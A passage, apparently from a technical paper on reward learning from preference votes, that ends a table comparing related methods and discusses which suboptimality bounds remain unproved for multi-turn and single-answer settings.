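| PROSTO | online | known kernel | none | regret in rewards |
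| Reward fit from beliefs | fixed log | linear in known features | transitions and observations only | error in the reward weights |

None of these works proves an end-to-end bound on the final policy's suboptimality gap when the reward network is trained by gradient descent on votes over trajectories. For conversations with several turns, such a bound would also have to cover how the transition model is trained.

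The single-answer case is closer to being proved, because H is 1 and the transitions are known. For a fixed list of answers, the pessimistic bound would follow from Theorem 1. A full proof would also need error bars for answers outside that list, and a guarantee that reinforcement learning finds a policy with a nearly maximal pessimistic score.
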